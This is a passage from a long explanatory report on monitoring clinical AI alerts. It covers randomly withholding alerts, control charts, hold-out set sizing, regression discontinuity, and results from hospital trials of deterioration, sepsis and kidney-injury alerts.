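Randomisation tended to help the PPV and NPV charts by making their weights less extreme, but it made little difference to the over-confidence chart. This doesn't show that hospitals can do without randomisation, because the simulated clinicians based their decisions only on the model's predictions, so exchangeability held by design. On a real ward, doctors also act on things that nobody records, and randomisation would remove the resulting bias. The simulations also treated the clinicians' treatment probabilities as known almost exactly, which favoured the PPV and NPV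 charts that used ordinary records.

Randomising whether an alert appears leaves the treatment decision with the doctor. Randomising the treatment itself would often be hard to justify for a single alert. Few hospitals, for example, would choose at random whether a patient with suspected sepsis receives antibiotics.

### Extensions and live use

Researchers have since applied CUSUM charts to more kinds of medical AI, though much of this work concerns models that read images. For example, *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) uses a CUSUM chart in a simulation to track a model's sensitivity as the mix of patients changes. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues also use CUSUM to check for declining performance in *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2026). These models detect disease that is already present, so verification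 bias is a bigger problem for them than treatment.

*KAISEN* (2026) applies the CUSUM to fairness in clinical risk models by tracking differences in error rates between groups of patients. It describes its method as an initial probe, not a validated clinical tool. Its formulation includes each patient's features, group and recorded outcome, but no term for treatment. If staff acted on alerts more often for one group than another, that group would have fewer recorded events among its flagged patients, and the chart could signal a change in fairness when only the care had changed.

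Other methods test whether a model's predictions are affecting outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a procedure that tests interventions on a set number of cases and returns a yes or no answer. It also outlines how to repeat the test over time, because a model's influence can grow or fade. Fybish and Susnjak describe CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, which aims to identify whether the model or something external caused a change in a stream of data. That distinction would help a monitoring team, since an alarm from Feng's charts doesn't identify the cause of a change.

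Hospitals can also chart something other than the patient's outcome. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) considers systems in which one AI program judges the work of another, such as the notes written by an automated scribe. It proposes CUSUM charts of how often clinicians disagree with the judge in random audits. This avoids waiting for an outcome that treatment may have changed, but clinicians who come to trust the judge may disagree with it less often even when it is wrong. The paper also warns that switching off a faulty judge can remove a safeguard, so a hospital should check its fallback in advance.

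No hospital appears to have published results from a live alert monitored with a chart that allows for treatment. Some hospitals may use such charts without reporting it, but the published methods don't yet fit many alerts. Feng and colleagues assume that each patient appears once, that records clearly show who was treated, and that the outcome is known immediately. CHARTWatch meets none of these conditions because it makes predictions hourly, staff respond in different ways, and outcomes may take days to appear.

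## How withholding alerts at random recovers the missing comparison

The corrections and control charts described so far work only if some flagged patients go untreated, and most also require assumptions about why. A hospital can avoid this by creating the comparison group itself. The model scores every patient as usual. When patients' scores first cross the alert threshold, the computer randomly withholds a set share of the alerts, storing them without showing them to anyone. These patients form the withheld arm, and patients whose alerts staff can see form the shown arm. Apart from chance differences, the two arms contain the same mix of patients, even in traits that doctors notice at the bedside but nobody records.

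### What each arm measures

Suppose the hospital in the thousand-patient example withholds half of its 200 alerts at random. Of the 100 patients whose alerts are withheld, 40 have the event, compared with 20 of the 100 whose alerts are shown. The 40% is the PPV under usual care, and it matches the model's prediction. The difference of 20 percentage points is the effect of showing the alert.

An earlier table gave five explanations for a 20% event rate among patients flagged at a predicted risk of 40%, ranging from a very effective alert to a harmful one. The shown arm has a 20% event rate under all five, but the withheld arm would have a rate of 60%, 40%, 30%, 20% or 10%, depending on which explanation is true. Measuring the withheld arm's rate can therefore distinguish explanations that even a million ordinary records could not.

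The same comparison works at each score. Let s be the predicted risk, u(s) the event rate among withheld patients with that score, and o(s) the rate among shown patients. The gap between prediction and outcome in ordinary records then splits into two parts:

s − o(s) = [s − u(s)] + [u(s) − o(s)].

The first bracket is the model's error in forecasting risk under usual care, and the second is the average number of events each alert prevents. In this invented example, the model is accurate at moderate scores but overestimates risk at high ones.

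| Predicted risk | Event rate, alert withheld | Event rate, alert shown | Model's error | Effect of alerting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 16% | 0 points | 4 points |
| 40% | 40% | 28% | 0 points | 12 points |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 10 points | 20 points |
| 80% | 60% | 30% | 20 points | 30 points |

Without the withheld arm, a quality team would see that only 30% of patients with a score of 80% had the event, but would not know how much of the 50-point gap came from model error and how much from care prompted by the alert. The withheld arm lets the team recalibrate the score from 80% to 60% and keep the alert, which is helping these patients more than any others.

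Sensitivity and the AUC also depend on the unflagged patients. If the hospital withholds 10% of the 200 alerts, the withheld arm has 20 patients and about 8 events, and each of these patients counts ten times. Unflagged patients count once, since the alert did not affect their care. This is the inverse weighting described earlier, but the hospital chose the probabilities, so nobody has to estimate them or assume that doctors' choices were unrelated to risk. Corbin and colleagues used the same principle in a simulation that suppressed a random 5% of alerts.

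Randomisation does not correct a label that depends on which tests and treatments staff order. In the earlier sepsis example, the alert prompted more cultures and antibiotics, which raised the recorded rate of sepsis among flagged patients from 30% to 48%. The arms with and without alerts would show the same difference, so the alert would seem to cause sepsis even though patients in both arms were equally ill. The team would need to use an outcome that is recorded whether or not staff order tests, such as death, or test both arms in the same way.

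### A withheld alert is not a withheld treatment

Patients in the withheld arm can still receive every treatment the hospital offers. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about hold-out sets, in which doctors treat patients as usual without seeing a score. A doctor who notices that a withheld patient is getting worse will act. The withheld arm therefore estimates risk under usual care, not the untreated risk that Sperrin and colleagues want to monitor.

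In the earlier example where doctors already treated a third of flagged patients before the alert, randomly withholding alerts would give event rates of 40% without the alert and 24% with it, a difference of 16 points. The treatment itself lowers risk by 24 points, from 48% to 24%, but the alert changes treatment for only two thirds of the patients.

An analyst can recover the treatment's effect by dividing the difference in event rates by the difference in treatment rates, which gives 16 / (2/3), or 24 points. Statisticians call this an instrumental variable analysis. It is valid only if the alert affects the outcome solely through that treatment and never leads a doctor to withhold it. It would not work for CHARTWatch, because its alerts also prompt extra nursing checks and visits from doctors.

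If the two arms have the same event rate, the treatment may be ineffective, staff may be ignoring the alerts, or doctors may already have known which patients were in danger. Clinicians told Colacci's team that they had expected 36 of 100 CHARTWatch alerts, so the last explanation is a real possibility. Treatment records from both arms help separate these explanations. The calibration estimate is sound in all three cases because it comes from the withheld arm alone.

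### Alerts, patients, clinicians, wards or weeks

A hospital can randomise at several levels, and some effects of the alert can leak into the withheld arm at each of them.

| What the hospital randomises | How the alert can still affect withheld patients | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Each alert | The same patient may trigger a later alert that staff see | Measures a delay more than an absence |
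| Each patient | The same staff treat both arms and learn from the shown alerts | Hard to measure how much they learn |
| Each clinician | Several clinicians usually share a patient | Few clinicians, who differ in skill |
| Each ward | Staff and patients move between wards | Needs many wards |
| Each week or month | Staff remember what they learned while alerts were on | Seasons and new policies affect the comparison |

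Randomising each alert separately works poorly for models that score patients repeatedly. If the hospital withholds 10% of alerts, a patient who triggers three has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having all three withheld. Most patients in the withheld arm would get their first visible alert later. The hospital can avoid this by randomising each patient once for the whole stay. It also has to remove the score from everywhere else it appears. At St. Michael's, that would include the doctors' handover list and the emails that charge nurses use to assign staff.

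The main problem with one draw per patient is that staff learn which kinds of patient trigger alerts. After a few months, a nurse may recognise such a patient and call a doctor without an alert. Suppose this leads staff to treat 20% of the withheld patients in the running example. The withheld arm's event rate falls from 40% to 36%, so the model appears to overestimate risk by 4 points and the alert appears to prevent 16 events per 100 patients instead of 20. Shared staff can also bias the result in the other direction. If nurses leave withheld patients to attend to alerted ones, the withheld patients get less attention than they would have had without the model.

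Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, examine how the share of cases with a visible prediction can affect decision makers' willingness to follow predictions. They propose that decision makers may follow predictions more when they see them often, less when they see too many high-risk predictions to handle, and less when they see many errors. In all three patterns, an alert for one case affects what happens in the next, which breaks a standard assumption of randomised trials.

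In their first pattern, clinicians follow a larger share of alerts when they see alerts more often. On a ward, for example, they might follow 30% of alerts when they hardly ever see one and 70% when they see one for every eligible patient, with the share rising linearly in between. If the hospital withheld half of the alerts, clinicians would follow 50% of those they saw, and the trial would underestimate how much the alert would change care in full use. If it withheld only 10%, they would follow 66%, which is much closer to 70%. In the second pattern, the trial would overestimate the change, because withholding half of the alerts also halves the workload and clinicians respond to a larger share of those that remain.

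Raji and Liu suggest randomising decision-makers, so that one person sees predictions for every case and another sees none. Otherwise, how often a person sees predictions can change how they respond to them. They illustrate this with data from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a single judge saw a risk score only for defendants with even case numbers. They simulated judges who ignore the score if they see it in less than 60% of cases. Changing how often these judges saw the score changed its estimated effect on decisions up to tenfold for one group of defendants, but hardly at all for another. A test that reshuffles the order of cases would not detect this, because the share of cases with a visible score stays the same.

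The three patterns are assumptions that Raji and Liu have not yet tested on real decision-makers, and judges work alone far more than ward doctors do. All three assume that people return to their usual practice whenever no score appears, so the withheld arm would still give the correct usual-care risk, and only the estimated effect of the alert would be wrong. A nurse who learns which patients trigger alerts would bias both estimates.

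Randomising whole wards limits this learning, but patients on the same ward tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient provides less information. The usual correction multiplies the required number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per ward and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 100 flagged patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.02, a trial needs about three times as many patients, and few hospitals have enough wards to provide them.

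Randomising by time can require fewer sites. In a stepped-wedge design, every site eventually gets the alerts, but start dates are randomly assigned. Raldow, Raja and colleagues used this design across 48 primary care clinics of the University of California, Los Angeles, to test a programme that offered extra care to patients whom an AI model had identified as at risk. Because more sites use the alerts in later months, analysts have to separate the effect of the alerts from any general trend. Once the last site has started, no patients have their alerts withheld, so continued monitoring has no comparison group.

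### Before launch, at launch and afterwards

What hospitals can learn from hiding predictions depends on when they hide them. Before launch, they can run a silent trial, in which clinicians see none of the model's predictions. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, recommends using this stage to check calibration, accuracy in subgroups, missing data, delays and how often the model is applied to patients it was not built for. Alerts cannot affect outcomes during a silent trial, so every patient's outcome can be used to measure accuracy under usual care, which makes the trial faster for this purpose than any later design.

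A silent period, when the model runs but nobody sees its alerts, can't measure the effect of those alerts, and its results go out of date. The pandemic, for example, made CHARTWatch's silent period a poor baseline for the following two years.

Leuchter, Turner and Ouyang proposed a short randomised launch in *NEJM AI* in 2025. A hospital introducing an alert would first show it for a random share of eligible patients, then extend it to everyone if it worked. This would measure both the alert's effect and the model's calibration at launch. Staff would have had little time to learn from the alerts, so those lessons would have little influence on the care of patients whose alerts were withheld. But staff would also still be getting used to the system, so the alert's effect may grow or fade later.

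*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, argues that conventional trials suit AI poorly because a model may be obsolete by the end of a trial lasting a year or more. It also warns that a change in a disease's definition during a trial, such as the 2016 redefinition of sepsis in international guidelines, would cause "catastrophic confounding". This seems overstated for a trial that randomises patients throughout, because the new definition would apply to both arms from the same day. The comparison would remain fair, although its average would combine results under two definitions. The concern about obsolete results is stronger, and it also applies to a short launch, whose findings describe one version of the model in one year.

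A permanent withheld arm addresses this by hiding a small share of alerts, perhaps 5% or 10%, for as long as the model is in use. *Clinical deployment environments* makes a related case for continuous evaluation. An algorithm, unlike a drug, has no fixed active ingredient, so no single trial can establish that it will keep working. Monitoring teams can feed the withheld patients' outcomes into the control charts described in the previous section, without making assumptions about which patients doctors choose to treat. The hospital would also notice if an alert stopped helping patients.

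A hold-out set supplies clean records for retraining. Chislett and colleagues compare it to the control arm of a trial but note that it is meant to help update the model, not to measure the model's effect. If the hospital chooses the set at random, though, the same patients can be used for both. Volunteers would be less useful, because they differ from other patients and the retrained model would fit them best. Choosing whole hospitals or regions keeps the score away from the staff who treat held-out patients, but those places may not represent the rest.

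Every design also raises the question of whether a hospital may hide a prediction from the people treating a patient, and the answer depends partly on how many patients the design requires.

### How many alerts it takes

The standard formula for comparing two event rates, p₁ and p₂, in arms of equal size gives the number of patients in each arm as

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

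The constant gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a fall from 40% to 20%, a hospital needs about 80 patients in each arm. To detect a fall from 10% to 8%, it needs about 3,200 in each. The difference between the rates matters most, because halving it roughly quadruples the number of patients needed.

When the arms are unequal, the smaller one limits the precision. The table compares withholding half the alerts with withholding 10%, and converts the totals into time at CHARTWatch's rate of 2.6 alerts a day. Real trials would take longer because some of those alerts are repeats for the same patient.

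| Event rate, withheld and shown | Share withheld | Patients in the withheld arm | All flagged patients | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | 50% | About 80 | About 160 | 2 months |
| 40% and 20% | 10% | About 51 | About 510 | 6½ months |
| 10% and 8% | 50% | About 3,200 | About 6,400 | 7 years |
| 10% and 8% | 10% | About 1,900 | About 19,300 | 20 years |

Withholding the alert for 10% of patients takes about three times as long as withholding it for half, but fewer patients go without it before the hospital learns whether it works. If the alert halves a 40% risk, about 16 preventable events occur with the even split and about 10 with the 10% design. The even split would be better if the alert were harmful, because under the slower design most patients' alerts are still shown. A single ward cannot detect a fall in risk from 10% to 8% in a reasonable time, so measuring a benefit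 that small would take a trial across many hospitals.

Measuring calibration also takes more patients than a small arm can quickly provide. A hospital that withholds 10% of its alerts needs 1,000 alerts to collect 100 withheld patients, which would take more than a year at CHARTWatch's rate. If 40 of the 100 have the event, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 50%, which rules out a true risk of 20% but not one of 33%. For a rarer event, with 10 cases in 100 patients, the interval is about 5% to 18%, so the model's prediction could be about half or double the real risk.

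Dividing the patients by score makes the estimates even less precise. With 25 patients in each of four score bands, an observed rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way, so the table that separated the model's error from the alert's effect would mostly reflect chance. Narrowing the margin to 5 points at a single score would require withholding alerts for about 370 patients, out of about 3,700 alerts.

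A control chart can give a useful warning before then. The chart in the previous section needed about 75 untreated patients to detect that flagged patients had a true risk of 20% instead of 40%. If 10% of alerts are withheld, collecting that many patients takes about 750 alerts, or nine and a half months. If staff treat 80% of the patients they see flagged, using every patient they leave untreated would be twice as fast, but the result would depend on which patients doctors chose not to treat.

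### Choosing the size of a hold-out set

Retraining usually takes many more patients than checking a single event rate, because the new model has to learn how dozens of features relate to risk. If the hold-out set is too small, the new score will be poor for everyone who uses it, and if it is too large, many patients go without a score for little gain. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, turn this trade-off into a cost function:

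ℓ(n) = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here N is the total number of patients, and n is the number held out. The average cost is k₁ for a patient without a score and k₂(n) for a patient whose doctor uses a score trained on n held-out patients. Cost can mean the number of events, money or any other measure of harm. As n grows, k₂(n) falls, quickly at first and then slowly.

Each additional patient held out loses the benefit of the score, k₁ − k₂(n), but slightly improves the score for the other N − n patients. The best holdout size is the one at which this loss equals the total gain to the other patients. The researchers prove that there is exactly one such size if more training data always help, with diminishing returns, and if a good enough score is better than none while a poor enough one is worse.

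In one of their test cases, N is 100,000, k₁ is 0.4 and k₂(n) is 10,000n^(−1.2) + 0.2. Their formula then gives these costs:

| Patients held out | Cost per patient using the score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.56 | 55,600 |
| 10,000 | 0.36 | 36,300 |
| 27,000 | 0.25 | 28,900 |
| 60,000 | 0.22 | 32,700 |

If nobody used a score, the total would be 40,000, so a score trained on 5,000 patients is worse than none. Holding out more than twice the best number of patients adds 13% to the total, while holding out less than a fifth of the best number nearly doubles it. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues therefore advise choosing a holdout set that is too large rather than too small.

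Their medical example is pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk, and doctors can use a score called ASPRE to decide who should take it. The researchers imagine a population of 5 million with 80,000 pregnancies a year and a score that is updated every five years, so N, the number of pregnancies between updates, is 400,000. They measure cost as the number of cases of pre-eclampsia.

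They did not have the original ASPRE data, so they used synthetic records to estimate how accuracy improves with sample size. One method gave a best size of 10,271 women for the group without scores (90% confidence interval 8,103 to 12,438), and another gave 13,313. The expected numbers of cases over five years were almost identical, at 8,172 and 8,164, because the expected number changes little with group size near its minimum. With either method, about 3% of women would go without a score.

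These results depend on uncertain inputs. The paper gives k₁ as 0.0235 in one place and 0.022 in another. It also describes aspirin as reducing the risk to 63% of its untreated level, but its formula reduces the risk to 37%. Depending on which value of k₁ is used, the 10,271 women would have between about 17 and 32 more cases than with the score.

The best size for a hold-out set grows more slowly than the population. If the score's squared error falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the size of the hold-out set, a population 100 times larger needs a hold-out set only 10 times larger. Hold-out sets therefore suit national scores such as Scotland's SPARRA better than local ones. The general medicine ward at St. Michael's admits about 4,000 patients a year, so it would need about two and a half years to hold out 10,271 patients, even if it held out every patient it admitted.

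Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues also compare using a hold-out set with never updating the score and with updating it on all patients. They prove that the harm from an inaccurate score grows at least in proportion to the population under both alternatives, but more slowly with a hold-out set. The proof assumes that risks drift over time, that a more accurate score leads to less harm, and that nobody can fully reconstruct what would have happened without the score. They argue that the third assumption usually holds even when a hospital records treatments, because the hospital rarely knows how much the score influenced each decision. A hospital that could meet the causal assumptions described earlier might need fewer held-out patients or none.

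The cost function also assumes that outcomes for held-out patients, who receive no score, don't depend on how many patients are held out. This assumption fails if clinicians apply what they learn from the scores to held-out patients. The researchers suggest assigning some clinicians only to held-out patients. They add that any lasting change in practice becomes part of usual care, which the next model should reflect.

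Their hold-out set comes from patients seen shortly before each update, so its records are recent. This is efficient for retraining, but for most of the five years no patients have their scores withheld. A service that also wants to monitor the score would need to withhold it for some patients throughout. If a system affects care only through alerts, the hospital could retrain on the patients whose alerts were withheld, suitably weighted, together with all unflagged patients, whose records alerts have not affected.

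### Testing with random predictions

In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl propose a test for a more basic question, whether predictions influence outcomes in a given setting at all. A computer randomly assigns each case a prediction of "event" or "no event", and the analyst compares how often the event occurs in the two groups. The test doesn't require a trained model, so researchers can run it while they are still collecting data.

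If the event rates in the two groups are α₀ and α₁, the estimated number of cases needed in each is

N = χ² × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²],

where χ² is 3.841 at the 5% significance level. For rates of 40% and 20%, N is about 40, and for 10% and 8% it is about 1,570. These are half the numbers in the power calculation above because the formula finds the size at which an average result only just reaches significance. A test of that size would miss a real effect about half of the time, so a hospital should roughly double N.

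The formula also defines what the researchers call regions of indistinguishability, the combinations of event rates that a test with a fixed number of cases can't reliably tell apart. With 100 patients in each group and a rate of 40% in one, the region includes any rate between about 27% and 54% in the other. In their simulations, even 10,000 cases per group were too few to detect very small differences. If an alert's effect is too small for the test to detect reliably, a negative result doesn't mean the outcomes are uncontaminated.

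Random predictions differ from withheld alerts because they give clinicians false information. In the thousand patients, a coin toss would flag about 100 of the 200 high-risk patients and 400 of the 800 low-risk ones. If staff treated everyone flagged and the treatment halved every patient's risk, the event rates would be 12% without an alert and 6% with one. Detecting that difference with 80% power requires about 350 patients per group, compared with 80 when the hospital withholds real alerts. Most of the treatment would also go to people who hardly need it, and staff would soon stop trusting the system.

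The test doesn't measure any model's calibration either, because a coin flip decides each prediction. It also assumes that predictions affect everyone in a similar way. If alerts helped half of the patients and harmed the rest equally, the two groups would have the same event rate and the test would detect no effect. The researchers acknowledge that when effects differ between patients, the test can confirm that predictions influence outcomes but can't rule it out.

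Gower-Winter and Krempl had no medical data with randomly assigned predictions, so they used records from a Japanese fashion website that had placed some recommended clothes at random on the left or right of the page. They treated position as the prediction and clicks as the outcome. Their test found an effect among men (p = 0.014) but not among women (p = 0.87), and it detected the effect in only about half of the random samples of 100,000 records drawn from the men's data. In other experiments, the test did better than the check on rising sensitivity proposed by Adam and colleagues while using a tenth as many records, though Gower-Winter and Krempl had to rebuild that check from a written description.

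CheckerBoard drift detection tests for a model's influence in a continuing stream of data. A hospital with a withheld arm can test for that influence more directly by comparing outcomes between the shown and withheld arms. A difference is evidence that the model's real alerts are changing outcomes.

### Patients on either side of the threshold

Hospitals that can't withhold alerts at random may still be able to estimate the effect of an alert by comparing patients just above and below the alert threshold. A patient with a predicted risk of 19.9% is almost the same as one with 20.1%, but only the second triggers an alert. A regression discontinuity analysis fits one line to the outcomes below the threshold and another to those above it, and takes the gap between the lines at the threshold as the effect of the alert. In the earlier calibration example, the gap at the 20% threshold was 4 points.

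The comparison is fair only if nothing else changes at the threshold and staff can't push a patient's score across it. It would be unfair if a hospital also used a score of 20% to decide who gets a monitored bed, or if nurses repeated a borderline blood test hoping to trigger the alert. Clinicians who can see the score may also treat patients just below the threshold, which makes the difference between them and patients just above it smaller. If the hospital updates the model or moves the threshold, it can use the related method from *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models*, described earlier.

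Regression discontinuity needs many patients because it compares only those near the threshold. To distinguish 20% from 16% with 80% power, the hospital needs about 1,400 patients on each side of the threshold. If one alert in ten falls close enough, the hospital needs 14,000 alerts, which would take 15 years at CHARTWatch's rate. Analysts can include patients further away, but they must then model how risk rises with the score. If they fit a straight line to a curved relationship, they can create a false gap at the threshold or hide a real one.

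The result also applies only at the threshold. An alert that prevents 4 events per 100 patients there may prevent 40 per 100 among patients with a score of 80%, or none if those patients are too ill to benefit. Outcomes just below the threshold can be used to check the model's calibration at that score, but not to estimate the sickest patients' risk under usual care.

A hospital could combine the two approaches in a tie-breaker design. It would withhold alerts at random only in a band around the threshold, for example between 20% and 30%, and show every alert above that band. This removes the need to fit lines on either side of the threshold and limits withholding to the patients it would harm least, but the hospital still would not know the calibration of the highest scores, where alerts change outcomes most.

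## What trials and staged roll-outs of alerts have found

Several health systems have calculated alerts for some patients without showing them to clinicians. Most did so to test whether the alert helped patients, but their results also show how much an alert changes the outcomes used to judge a model. If a model is perfectly calibrated under usual care, its O:E ratio among patients whose alerts are visible equals the relative risk, the event rate with the alert divided by the rate without it. For example, with a relative risk of 0.84, 84 events would occur among these patients for every 100 the model predicted.

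This shortcut works only if a study reports how often the predicted event occurred among the patients the model flagged, and few studies do.

### Fewer deaths after an alert

The largest comparison of flagged patients comes from Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which runs the hourly deterioration model whose alerts Schuler and colleagues counted in three ways. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) followed the model's introduction at 19 hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019. The alert fired when a patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours reached 8%. A remote nurse then checked the chart and contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and called the doctor. Ward staff did not see the scores, so the model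 could influence care almost only through its alerts.

Patients reached the alert threshold in 15,487 hospital stays when the alert was live and in 28,462 when the hospital had not yet switched it on. Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of patients had died when the alert was live, compared with 20.4% when it was not. After adjusting for severity of illness and the general trend in deaths, Escobar and colleagues found a relative risk of death of 0.84 with the alert (95% interval 0.78 to 0.90). Admissions to intensive care also fell (relative risk 0.91, 0.84 to 0.98), even though doctors could respond to an alert by moving the patient there early.

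The unadjusted death rate among flagged patients fell at all 19 hospitals. The alerts may not explain the whole fall, because each hospital's period with alerts came after its period without them, and deaths may have been falling anyway. At one hospital the rate dropped from 23% to 9%, but that hospital joined three months before the study ended and had only 109 flagged stays after joining. Kaiser chose the order in which hospitals received the alerts at random for only the first three. For the rest, the order depended on geography and on when installation teams were available.

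The researchers also couldn't identify what had saved the patients. The groups showed no clinically significant differences in vital-sign checks, treatments or decisions about resuscitation, so the researchers could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture as the explanation. Such a change would also matter for monitoring, because it would have lowered patients' risk under usual care and made the model's predictions out of date.

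The death rate hardly changed among patients who never reached the threshold (relative risk 0.97, 0.93 to 1.02), which is some evidence against a large improvement across the whole hospital. The small change also supports using the NPV, which stays accurate only if alerts don't change unflagged patients' care. But admissions to intensive care fell by 6% among these patients too, so their care may have changed somewhat.

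SCREEN, a stepped-wedge trial in Saudi Arabia, provides stronger evidence because it randomised the dates on which 45 wards in five hospitals began to see a sepsis alert. The alert used qSOFA, a score that counts three warning signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion), and fired when a patient had at least two. Until a ward's start date, the software ran the alert silently. After that, the alert went to the patient's nurse and doctor, who were expected to acknowledge it, according to NEJM Journal Watch. *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among 60,055 patients, the adjusted relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 0.85 with visible alerts (0.77 to 0.93).

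Sensible Medicine, a newsletter that comments on medical research, criticised the paper for stressing the relative reduction without discussing whether the absolute one was large enough to matter. A reader commented there that the unadjusted death rate was slightly higher with visible alerts, at 3.2% against 3.1%. The adjusted reduction and the higher unadjusted rate can both be correct, because more wards had the alert in the later months. SCREEN ran from October 2019 to July 2021, and the hospitals gave some of its wards over to Covid patients. If deaths rose during the pandemic, the unadjusted comparison would hide a real benefit. But the benefit appears only after a statistical adjustment for time, and conditions were changing fast during the trial.

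SCREEN's relative risk of 0.85 is for everyone on the wards, the large majority of whom never triggered an alert, and not for flagged patients alone. A 15% reduction from 3.1% is about half a percentage point. If that whole reduction came from the 14.6% of patients who triggered a visible alert, their death rate fell by about 3 percentage points, close to the adjusted difference of 3.8 points at Kaiser.

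Before the alerts became visible, 17.6% of patients triggered one. The rate differed once staff could see them, although the rule was the same, so either the patients were different or staff measured and recorded the warning signs differently. If seeing the alert changes who triggers it, the patients flagged before and after are no longer similar groups, which is a reason to compare whole wards, as the trial did.

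A third large study, which randomised 74 hospital units in two American health systems and covered about 60,000 admissions, also found fewer deaths. It tested a machine-learning model that uses nurses' notes and records, as they write them, to detect signs of deterioration. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital on units with the model and 0.95% on the others, a difference of one death per 250 patients. These figures again include everyone on the units. A visible alert could also change how nurses write their notes, which would affect the model's next score.

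### Alerts that made no measurable difference

Other trials randomised individual patients and found no overall effect on outcomes. The most detailed tested a pop-up alert for acute kidney injury at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven Health System. The alert fires when creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys normally clear, rises in the blood. Because the injury has already begun by then, the trial shows what happens when a hospital makes an alert visible but doesn't test a prediction.

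Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomised 6,030 patients. The software generated alerts for everyone but displayed them for half. The main outcome, worsening kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days, occurred in 21.3% of patients with visible alerts and 20.9% of those with silent ones. The relative risk was 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13), so the alert is unlikely to have reduced these outcomes by more than about 7% on average.

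Clinicians responded to the alerts, but not much, ordering intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients with a visible alert and 34.8% of the others. The same clinicians treated both groups, so they might have learned from the visible alerts to look for kidney injury in everyone. Wilson and colleagues enrolled 20% more patients to allow for this, but noted that a larger sample would not remove the bias. Such learning should have shrunk the difference between the groups during the trial, and there was no sign that the difference changed.

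An earlier trial at the University of Pennsylvania randomised 2,393 patients with kidney injury and also found no benefit. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* gives the odds ratio for death with the alert as 1.16 (interval 0.81 to 1.68), a range wide enough to include a worthwhile benefit or a serious harm. Kollef and colleagues ran a randomised trial of deterioration alerts in 2014. Escobar and colleagues describe it as more rigorous than their own study but much smaller. Patients whose alerts were displayed in the Kollef trial had shorter hospital stays but were just as likely to die in hospital or go to intensive care.

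The kidney alerts may have made little difference because, as Wilson and colleagues note, acute kidney injury has no proven treatment strategy. Escobar and colleagues cite a study by Bedoya and colleagues in which an automated early-warning score produced so many alerts that nurses largely ignored them, and neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care changed.

NYU Langone Health in New York routinely tests the messages it sends to doctors and patients. Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones (2019), in *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing*, write that in one year the hospital showed doctors millions of reminders in the electronic record and made about 19,000 phone calls to patients after they went home. Advisory Board (2019) reports that when the hospital randomised the calls, which were meant to prevent readmissions, patients who received one were readmitted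 at the same rate as those who did not.

If a readmission model had chosen which patients to call, the calls would have hardly changed its labels on average. Horwitz's team considered calling only high-risk patients, who might benefit more, and those calls could change the labels.

Small changes in wording can also affect how clinicians respond. Fierce Healthcare's *NYU Langone took a page from other industries' playbooks to improve care* reports that rewriting a prompt about counselling smokers led doctors to write more prescriptions in one NYU project. Rewriting a risk alert could therefore change the model's measured PPV.

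*Using Rapid Randomized Trials to Improve Health Care Systems* compares this approach to A/B testing, in which a website shows different versions of a page to random visitors, and draws on more than 20 projects at NYU. Randomising individual patients also seems to be getting technically easier. Kaiser had neither the software nor the organisational approval to do it during its roll-out, but the Yale hospitals did it with a random-number rule in their Epic records system.

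### Opposite effects in different hospitals

The Yale average combined very different results from non-teaching and teaching hospitals. At the two non-teaching hospitals, 24.3% of patients with visible alerts had the main outcome, compared with 16.3% of those with silent alerts (relative risk 1.49, 1.12 to 1.98). Deaths accounted for most of the difference, at 15.6% against 8.6%. At the four teaching hospitals, the relative risk was 0.97 for the main outcome (0.87 to 1.07) and 0.89 for death (0.74 to 1.06).

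These figures imply about 30 more events than expected among patients with visible alerts at the non-teaching hospitals, and about 19 fewer at the teaching hospitals. The non-teaching hospitals had 13% of the patients, so the overall rate changed little. The safety board's checks during the trial also combined all six hospitals, which made harm at two of the smaller ones hard to notice.

The increase in deaths may be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare hospitals, but they divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. They could not explain the deaths by differences in the patients, and the extra fluids and tests did not seem to account for them either. But a possible doubling of deaths deserves investigation, and a hospital group that monitored only its overall event rate would have had no reason to investigate.

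Alerts may also help some patients and not others. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, describes a second analysis of the Pennsylvania trial, which had found no benefit overall. The analysis used uplift modelling to estimate how much difference the alert made for each patient. Older patients, women and people with lower initial creatinine seemed most likely to benefit. Such analyses can easily pick out chance patterns, so the findings need testing in a new trial.

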